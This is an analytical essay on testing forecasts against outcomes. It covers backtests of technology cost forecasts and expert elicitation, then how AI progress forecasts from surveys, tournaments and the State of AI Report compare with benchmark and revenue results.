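In a backtest, a researcher picks a past year, makes a forecast using only the data up to that year, and compares it with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this for every year and horizon their data allowed, basing each forecast on only the five most recent yearly changes. Limiting the horizon to 20 years gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies.

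Costs are more volatile for some technologies than for others, so each forecast error was divided by the size that the formula predicts for that technology and horizon. If the formula is right, all the rescaled errors should follow a single distribution. They did so fairly well when the formula included a large enough correlation between successive years. Without that correlation, the formula probably gives a range that is somewhat too narrow.

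Many of the thousands of forecasts cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent tests. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 shares nine years of shocks with one made in 1981 for 1991. The number of technologies, 53, is a better guide to the amount of evidence. Of these, 39 are listed as chemicals, a category that also includes metals such as aluminium. Only four are energy technologies: solar modules, concentrated solar power, Danish wind turbines and geothermal electricity.

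A backtest can hide later costs from the model, but researchers can still use their knowledge of what happened when they design the test. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept those with a statistically significant improvement over the full period. This filter removed six of the ten energy technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Nobody making forecasts in the early years of nuclear power could have known to leave it out. Trend forecasts are also likely to miss badly on technologies that looked promising and then became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond were open about the filter, which suited their aim of studying technologies that improve. They report that their basic results don't depend much on which data they include. This reduces the concern, but the method remains less well tested for technologies whose success is still in doubt.

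Hindsight can affect the choice of model too. A researcher who tries many formulas on the same history may choose one that fits its chance features. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, examines recent models that claimed to detect limits to the growth of solar and wind power, and finds that many of the results are not robust. He lists overfitting and selection bias among the possible problems. Moore's and Wright's laws are less prone to these problems because they have few adjustable parameters and are decades old, although researchers still choose how to model their errors.

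Backtests of Wright's law can also leak future information if the researcher uses actual production figures, because a forecaster at the time would have had to guess how fast the industry would grow. Such a backtest is a fair test of how well the method predicts cost for a known level of production, but it overstates how well the method would have predicted the price in a given year.

Way and co-authors (2022) used cost forecasts of this kind to estimate what different energy systems would cost. They validated their forecasting methods with backtests on more than 50 technologies, then applied them to three scenarios for the global energy system. They concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continued reliance on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. The backtests support the ranges for individual technologies more than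 the range for the whole system, because the width of the system's range depends on whether forecasts for different technologies err in the same direction. Meng and colleagues found such a shared error in 2019, and they list correlations between technologies as a subject for future work.

A forecast published before the outcome was known cannot have been influenced by it. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, a 2013 paper, used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. It predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

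The ends of those ranges show the expected size of the error in log cost and, according to the paper, are not confidence limits. If the errors follow a bell curve, such a range contains the outcome only about 57% of the time, and a 90% range for 2020 would run from about 1.4 to 25 cents. A cost of 15 cents in 2020 would therefore not be evidence of overconfidence. Anyone judging the forecast would also have to use the cost of home systems without storage, as the forecast did, because large solar farms are a different product.

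Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. A lower price in 2030, which they expected, would be only weak evidence for their method, because almost any forecaster would have predicted it. A more demanding test is to check how far the actual price lies from the middle of their full distribution, which is about $0.14, the result of a steady 10% fall each year from 2013.

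Meng and colleagues compared ranges that experts had stated before anyone knew the 2019 costs with model ranges that the researchers generated afterwards from old data. The experts therefore faced a harder test in one respect. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap in coverage, because the models didn't use later costs directly and also underestimated progress, which a model tuned with hindsight to fit the 2010s should not have done.

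### Ranges from past errors

A forecaster can also build a range from the errors of similar past forecasts, without assuming a random walk. Suppose an agency has published many five-year cost forecasts, and an analyst divides each actual cost by its forecast. If 5% of these ratios are below 0.5 and 5% are above 1.2, and the agency now forecasts a cost of 200, her 90% range is 100 to 240. The range extends further down than up because the agency has tended to forecast costs that were too high. The method corrects for this bias as well as for ranges that are too narrow.

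The errors have to come from real forecasts or backtests. Some analysts instead use residuals, the gaps between a fitted line and the data used to fit it. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which ranges built from residuals were too narrow. This is expected because fitting chooses the line that makes those gaps small. Future costs, which had no influence on the line, tend to lie further from it.

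Forecasters have few past errors from which to estimate uncertainty at long horizons. An agency with 30 years of annual forecasts has about 20 completed ten-year forecasts, but these overlap so much that they cover only two or three separate decades. With 20 errors, the estimate of the 5th percentile depends on the lowest one or two. Farmer and Lafond get a larger sample by pooling rescaled errors from many technologies, but the forecaster must then assume that the technology being forecast behaves like the others.

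The method also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. An agency that has revised its model after a decade of high forecasts may no longer have the same bias. If so, correcting for that bias again would push the range too low.

### Costs that fell, stalled and rose

Wiser, Rand and colleagues report that wind power costs fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted. The experts in a second survey, in 2020, expected costs to fall a further 37% to 49% by 2050, which would make them 50% lower than the 2015 group had predicted. The forecast for 2050 halved in five years, which suggests that the first one should have had a very wide range. The range of 37% to 49% covers both onshore and offshore wind, so it isn't a probability interval.

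A trend model might have missed this fall too. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46% over those five years, two to four times the long-term rate, and calls the recent reduction a historical anomaly. If progress returns to its usual pace, a forecaster who extends the trend from those five years would overestimate future cost reductions, the opposite of the experts' mistake. Under the random walk formula, the error of a ten-year forecast has 50% more variance when the drift is estimated from five changes instead of ten.

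Baumgärtner has since split the cost of electricity from wind and solar into components, such as equipment, installation and the output of a typical site, and forecast each separately. He concludes that solar costs will probably decline further, but that wind costs may soon reach a floor below which they can't easily go. A single trend line through total cost wouldn't show this floor until after the decline had slowed.

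Solar prices have also risen at times. Quartz reported that they rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, the main raw material for most panels, had become much more expensive. According to the 2013 solar forecast, industry experts expected an earlier rise in its data to be brief. Module prices did start falling again, so the experts' knowledge of a temporary shortage was useful. A random walk that started from the peak would have treated the higher price as permanent.

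*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together pointed to a battery price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024, 26 years early. The $100 figure comes from a curve fitted through widely scattered forecasts, so it can show that the experts were too pessimistic as a group, but not how many of their ranges missed the actual price. A strict comparison would also need the price of truck batteries.

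The paper's preferred learning curve has costs falling 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and gives a forecast of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The curve fits past data almost perfectly, but a backtest would be better evidence that it can predict future costs. The forecast also depends heavily on how fast production grows. Going from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings, which would take only six years at the paper's observed growth rate of 60% a year. The 2050 forecast therefore appears to assume that growth will be much slower, and anyone judging it later should check production growth as well as the price.

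Forecasts of clean energy costs have continued to be too high, especially for solar power and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025). But forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, as Farmer and Lafond note. The cost of nuclear electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three over the period they show, while solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. A critic's choice of technologies can therefore make experts look too pessimistic or too optimistic.

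Because forecasts have missed in both directions, correcting one by shifting it is also risky. Someone who noticed the optimism about nuclear power and raised all energy cost forecasts would have made the solar ones worse. Widening the range is safer when the forecaster doesn't know which kind of technology she has. The technology's design may help her tell. In the 2030 comparison by Meng and colleagues, the models' forecasts were lower for more modular technologies, which factories can make in many identical units, and higher for less modular ones.

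Analysts who forecast hydrogen costs also disagree about what the learning curve should describe. They can treat all electrolysers as one technology with a shared global history, or give each type and region its own curve. They can also separate the core of the device from the rest of the plant and from the construction work. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that such choices can change the projected cost substantially even when the learning rate stays the same. A range that allows for uncertainty about the learning rate but assumes one structure is therefore too narrow. Analysts usually respond by running several structures and shading the area between the results, but this shows only the spread of the models and has no stated probability.

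### Experts where no trend exists

Trend models need past data, and the random walk formula is unreliable with very few data points. To account for having to estimate $\sigma$, it multiplies the mean squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, where $m$ is the number of past changes. This factor is 1.3 with ten changes and 2 with five, and with three the mean squared error is infinite. A technology that nobody has sold yet has no past changes to use. CMCC notes that experts are often the only source of information in such cases, and they may know about developments that are not yet public.

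How well experts forecast the costs of established technologies is weak evidence of how well they will forecast the costs of new ones. The 2019 test could include only technologies with both expert ranges and observed costs, so it provides little evidence about the new technologies for which forecasters most need experts.

Experts may also have social reasons for caution. Gambhir, who has studied cost forecasting, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. An expert with that worry might raise her best estimate of future cost and leave the lowest plausible costs out of her range. Asking for the two ends of the range separately, which helped in laboratory experiments, would not remove this incentive.

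Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, start from the finding that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. They propose a hybrid elicitation that alternates between specialists in the technology and people who know about adoption and public policy. An engineer may know how to make a better turbine without knowing that governments are about to subsidise thousands of them. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Overconfident experts need wider ranges, but only later outcomes can show whether these were widened by the right amount.

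This proposal fits the results of the 2019 test well. If policy and market changes caused the shared error, specialists who thought only about engineering would have missed it. If they knew about a possible subsidy programme, they would also see that several technologies could become cheap together. Separate expert ranges and separate trend lines don't show this possibility.

A different approach is to ask experts about things they can judge more easily than cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method from 2024 in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each project needs to customise them. Analysts then match these ratings to the learning rates of existing technologies with similar designs. Simpler, more standardised technologies get ranges of faster learning rates.

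In a test by its developers, this method projected past cost ranges for concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules that overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This is encouraging, but wide ranges overlap with them more easily. All three technologies also became cheaper, and people rating a solar module's design today already know it succeeded. Ratings for a technology that failed or became more expensive would be a harder test.

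The way researchers question experts can also affect the answers. Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in a study of nuclear cost forecasts, noted that little was known about how an elicitation's design changes the probabilities experts give. A poor record may therefore reflect the questionnaire as much as the experts. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, describes experts' probability distributions as a possible addition to other evidence, and Farmer and Lafond similarly recommend using expert opinion and trend models side by side.

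When a trend model and experts disagree, their reasons can be more useful than an average of their forecasts. Suppose the model gives a 90% range of 18% to 77% of today's cost, and experts give 50% to 70%. The experts may know of a physical limit that rules out very low costs, or they may just be extending last year's price. If they can name the limit, the forecaster has a reason to raise her lower bound, and a later judge can check whether the limit held. If they can't, results from the 2010s support keeping the wider range.

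## AI forecasts made with ranges and probabilities

Many AI forecasts look only a year or two ahead, so a judge can check them much sooner than a ten-year cost forecast. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict where AI would stand a year later. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports answers from 421 people after filtering. On seven of the questions, respondents gave a median estimate and could add an 80% range.

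Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the answers with the outcomes. Five of the seven questions asked for the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI models.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
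| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
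| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Two of the starting levels changed because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. Epoch AI also raised its published OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the coverage of 85.8% may still refer to the lower figure.

### Where the median and the ranges disagree

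The median revenue forecast was $14.4 billion below the actual $30.4 billion, an error equal to 47% of the outcome or 90% of the forecast. By medians alone, this would be the survey's worst forecast of AI progress. But 64 of the 111 people who gave a range included the actual figure, so most of them considered it possible even though they expected much less. Their coverage was still 22 points below the nominal 80%, so the forecasts were poor even when judged by their ranges, though less so than the medians suggest.

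The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% against a result of 40.7%, yet nearly a quarter of the ranges missed. On OSWorld, the median was more than 12 points below the revised result, but only about a seventh of the ranges missed. A group's median can be accurate because its members err in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the o3 announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. The overall median of 40% was accurate partly because it combined the two groups.

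For public concern about technology, the median forecast was more than three times the outcome, a larger relative error than for revenue. However, 73% of ranges contained the outcome. The level had barely moved from 0.4%, so any range that started near that level and allowed for a modest rise included the outcome.

Part of the revenue miss came from an outdated starting level in the question. AI Digest gave respondents a level of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the level at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4 from the stated level. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, still 28% too low. On a log scale, the outdated starting level accounts for nearly half of the error, and faster-than-expected growth accounts for the rest.

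Hausfather and colleagues made the same kind of correction for emissions in old climate projections, but it is harder to justify here because climate modellers explicitly take emissions as given, while the AI Digest respondents could have looked up a newer revenue figure. Some may have done so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. If anchoring affected these forecasts, the organisers are partly responsible for the miss.

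Respondents may also have confused annualized revenue (one month's revenue times 12) with full-year revenue, which is much lower for a fast-growing company. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant full-year revenue and 22 were too vague to tell. Confusion therefore probably explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

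### Why the coverage figures are not a calibration record

Across the whole table, 702 of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, or 77.5%, which is close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated 80% ranges. This is not strong evidence of good calibration, because the ranges covered only seven outcomes rather than 906 independent ones.

Each percentage in the last column is the share of people whose range contained the outcome of a single event. If all 130 people who gave a range for Cybench had given the same one, the figure would have been 0% or 100%. If everyone had agreed in this way on each of seven questions, a well-calibrated group would have scored 100% on about five or six and 0% on the other one or two. Figures between 58% and 87% therefore mainly reflect how much the respondents disagreed and where the outcome fell among their views. They don't measure how often the same people's 80%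 ranges would contain the outcome across many different events.

The seven outcomes also share causes. Four of the benchmarks involve coding or using a computer. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath correlate closely with scores on the other three, perhaps because all five depend on the same ability. Revenue probably depends partly on that ability too. One breakthrough in training methods could have pushed six of the outcomes above most people's ranges at once.

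Giving a range was optional, and only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid one. These people may have thought harder about uncertainty, or they may have had more time. The medians in the table are based on everyone who answered, but the coverage is based only on this self-selected minority. The 111 people who gave ranges for revenue may also have had a higher median than the full group of 317.

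The respondents were not typical AI experts either. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. If these respondents underestimated the growth of AI companies, more sceptical groups would probably have underestimated it by more. However, their success in forecasting benchmarks may be a poor guide to how a panel of senior professors would have done.

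Epoch AI also gives the share of hits without the average width of the ranges, so readers can't calculate an interval score or tell whether the 87% hit rate on SWE-bench Verified reflects knowledge or caution. A few respondents also seem to have overlooked the theoretical maximum score on RE-Bench, which is about 1.82, because they forecast higher scores. Any part of a range above that limit makes the range wider without making a hit more likely.

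OpenAI grades how dangerous its models are in several areas, and survey respondents also gave the probability that each grade would rise during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no result.

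If the three events were independent, these forecasts would imply about a 12% chance of all three happening. The three median probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 a respondent would have scored by always saying 50%. But three events are too few to show much, and OpenAI decides the grades itself, so respondents had to predict the company's judgment as well as its technology. According to Epoch AI, respondents who wrote explanations mostly doubted that AI could give a novice meaningful help with a weapon, and this doubt was the main reason for the low figure.

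Short-term accuracy is also little help here in judging whose long-term forecasts are right. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030, the median date, forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner. Their average score was 0.059 against −0.014, a difference that Epoch AI found statistically insignificant. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and helped run the survey, notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that only a naive reading would take the respondents' being about right on benchmarks to mean that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030.

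### A tournament from before ChatGPT

Forecasts from 2022 had more time to go wrong. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that year, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related trends. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-term forecasting contests, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a procedure in which participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and finally worked in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts along the way. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Unlike the AI Digest respondents, the participants had months to think and a reason to argue with each other.

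*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known outcomes. Four of the outcomes concern AI. Three are scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

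| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three test scores, the meaning of the 9.7% average depends on how the organisers divided the possible outcomes into bins. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for a test score is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the actual score is exactly at its centre. The same forecast gives about 13% to a bin that is 5 points wide around the actual score, and about 50% to one that is 20 points wide. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't state the widths in its summary of the results, so readers can't tell from the percentages for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY alone how surprised the forecasters should have been. The institute does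 say that all three scores were significantly higher than participants had anticipated.

Bins cause fewer problems when a judge compares two groups, because both groups were given the same bins. The domain experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Bin width doesn't affect the Olympiad percentages if they are the chances of a gold medal by 2025. In that case, 2.3% is a very low probability for something that happened.

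Organisers can avoid the problem by asking for percentiles instead of bins. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two formats using simulations and five surveys of 1,147 people. In the simulations, it took fewer questions to identify skilled forecasters when the questions asked for percentiles, partly because of quirks in how bin forecasts are scored for accuracy. However, Haran's participants gave better-calibrated ranges with bins, and such forecasts can still be judged later as long as the bin boundaries are known.

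The domain experts' lead may also come from very few people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only five AI experts forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If the numbers were similar on the four resolved AI questions, one or two enthusiasts could have changed the experts' figure substantially.

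### Errors in the other direction

The same participants expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

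In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the specialists more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better AI forecasts may reflect optimism about their own subject as much as insight into it. Six outcomes are too few to settle this, but they are a reason not to assume that AI experts will also be more accurate than superforecasters when progress is slow.

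In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute judges AI forecasts by the probability they gave to what happened, but climate technology forecasts by their medians. A hydrogen price of $7.50 is 67% above the superforecasters' median, but it may have been well inside many of their ranges. The 32-fold error on carbon capture looks worse, but a forecaster who expected one large plant to open by 2024 could have been that far off because of a single delay.

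Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

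Much of the simple rules' success comes from the selection of questions. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change is very hard to beat on such questions. It must have done badly on the AI questions, because scores rose by more than people expected, and people presumably expected some rise. Testing whether AI forecasters have skill therefore requires comparing them with simple rules on AI questions alone, and four results are too few for that.

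The median of all participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extended trend. Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to what participants believed about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so we can't use it to decide whose long-term views to trust. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

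### Steinhardt's earlier forecasts

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to give full probability distributions for results on several benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. When the first forecasts resolved in 2022, language models had improved much faster than the forecasters expected, and the MMLU result was outside their 90% range.

A comment on Steinhardt's review, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, notes that the forecasting platform limited how large a standard deviation people could enter, which may have contributed to that miss. One forecaster had complained about the limit in his notes at the time, and he gave a 40% chance that his 90% range for MMLU would have contained the result if the platform had let him widen it. Such a limit can make people look overconfident when they wanted to express more uncertainty, but it can't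 explain why the result was above the range instead of below it.

Steinhardt repeated the exercise for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he writes that he has become somewhat more optimistic about experts. He thinks they can forecast accurately with a little training and the right incentives, and that their formal predictions are more trustworthy than their informal statements. The AI Digest survey's median forecasts for benchmarks were good, which fits this view, although its respondents had less training and weaker incentives than he had in mind.

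### Forecasts still waiting for their outcomes

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys of the same people can show who changes their mind in response to evidence and whose answers merely fluctuate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first full report, also explains how the institute pools individual answers into one distribution. The AI Digest survey has no pooled distribution. Its headline forecast is the median of the respondents' medians, so the group as a whole never published a range that a judge could score.

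In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task an AI model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. It measured length by the time a human expert would need, a method developed by the testing organisation METR. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR added a new model to its results on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so some people answered with information that others didn't have, as happened with o3 in the AI Digest survey.

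The panel also estimated when the length would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These answers can be tested for consistency before any outcome is known. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight hours around September 2027. Experts who gave both median answers must have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they didn't compare the two answers. The superforecasters' answers are easier to reconcile. The two medians may also come from different people, so the mismatch is worth asking the panel about but doesn't prove a mistake.

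The superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark earlier than the experts did, although in the 2022 tournament superforecasters gave rapid AI progress much less probability than the domain experts. Their excessive caution in 2022 is evidently not a fixed trait of superforecasters, but the people and the questions differ between the two studies.

The panel has also had a problem with wording. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked how likely each was to be the best match for reality. It then reported, for instance, a 28% chance of the slow scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that 28% was the chance that the slow scenario would match better than the other two, and the institute agreed to correct the report. The difference matters when someone later judges the forecast, because one scenario could be the best match even if reality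 resembled none of them.

AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, covering benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and AI's usefulness to workers and others. It closed on 25 January, and the outcomes will be known only after the end of the year. Some people have already begun to grade their own forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts on 14 January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on Planned Obsolescence, she explains that by early March she considered her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete much too conservative.

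Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits the writer's ten qualitative predictions in the summer, five months early. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had decided that AI had already disproved this prediction, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Reports published before the deadline will contain more underestimates than overestimates of the year's best score, even if forecasters make both errors equally often. The best score can only rise during the year, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong in March, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Cotra's early verdict on software is accurate, but it shouldn't count as evidence of a general bias until her other forecasts have reached their deadlines. In one of them, she gives a median of $110 billion for the combined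 annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

### Predictions with no probability

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer public record than any of these surveys. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 that it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

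This record doesn't show whether the authors were well calibrated, because they attached no probabilities to their predictions. If they thought each prediction had an even chance, 33 hits out of 69 (48%) is almost exactly what they should have expected. If they were 80% sure of each, they were badly overconfident. The same record could also be impressive, since most of the predictions, according to the authors, concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a specific acquisition. If a well-informed outsider would have given each event a 20% chance, about 14 hits would have been normal, and 33 would show a great deal of skill.

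The success rate also depends on how the 13 partial grades are counted. It is 48% if they are all misses and 67% if they are all hits. For the ten predictions made in 2025, five of which were partly right, the range is 20% to 70%. The forecasters give partly right predictions half credit, but they grade themselves and advise readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion.

The State of AI Report publishes the reasons for its grades, so readers can check them. One prediction was that opposition to data centres would spread across the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. The report graded it as partly right because the opposition had become a campaign issue, but a stricter judge would have waited for the November elections. Another prediction was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The report counted it as correct after the model Kimi K3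 took first place in a ranking for web development, but noted that this was a lead on one task, not in general.

Many misses were errors of timing. In 2018, the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. The prediction was graded as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Because it had a one-year deadline and no probability, being three years early looked the same as being completely wrong. A range of dates, such as an 80% chance of it happening between 2019 and 2024, would have let a judge give credit for the direction and see how much uncertainty there was in the forecast date.

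The authors found they did best on industry, at 75% with half credit, and worst on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each. This is plausible, since a single person can stop a deal or change a policy. But those two categories had only four predictions each, so one more hit would have raised either score to as much as 63%.

### Slow-progress bias or a few linked surprises

One explanation for all these results is that forecasters systematically expect AI to progress too slowly. Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament's participants underestimated language models, and the AI Digest respondents underestimated Cybench scores, revenue and the weapons risk.

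The other explanation is that most of the ranges were reasonable and a few connected surprises landed in their upper tails. Language models improved across mathematics, exams and reading for overlapping reasons, so the tournament's four AI results may amount to one or two surprises. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 using the domain experts'. With a common cause, the chance could be much higher, but it can't exceed the probability of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for domain experts.

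Ordinary bad luck could easily explain the experts' 8.6% forecast. Events given a 2.3% chance, as the superforecasters gave this one, should also happen occasionally among 38 questions, and reviewers highlighted this one because it was surprising. But several other developments in AI were pointing towards this result by 2025, and the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the three test scores, so bad luck alone is a strained explanation for their forecasts.

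Repeated misses in the same direction would suggest bias, as they did for the emissions paths in old climate projections. The best evidence for bias in AI forecasts from around 2022 comes from two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Language model results on both surprised Steinhardt's forecasters while the tournament was taking place, and the tournament's participants then underestimated progress on the same two benchmarks.

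The 2025 survey fits this pattern less well. Four of its five benchmark results were above the median forecast, but two of those were only trivially above it, and the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, was 7 points below it. Some of the most successful respondents also overestimated progress on particular questions. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth out of 413, and his worst result relative to others was an overestimate for SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises. Alternatively, AI Digest may have attracted people who had always expected fast progress, in which case the field as a whole might be as cautious as before.

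Revenue is the clearest remaining underestimate, although 58% of the ranges contained the outcome. A forecaster who responded by raising all her AI forecasts would have made her 2025 answers on SWE-bench Verified and public concern worse. Extending the upper end of the range would do less harm. Suppose she had forecast revenue of $16 billion with an 80% range of $8 billion to $25 billion. Her interval score, where lower is better, would have been 71. With the same median and an upper limit of $35 billion, it would have been 27. If revenue had been $16 billion, the wider range would have scored 27 instead of 17.

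## When the AI result is itself uncertain

The checks on AI forecasts so far have mostly treated each outcome as an exact number. But many AI outcomes are estimates with their own uncertainty ranges, like observed temperature and forcing in the climate tests, so whether a forecast range counts as a hit can depend on how the outcome was measured.

METR's time horizon is the best-known case. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human needs. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or an estimate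 when there is no reliable timing. METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but that success rate is an average over quite different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

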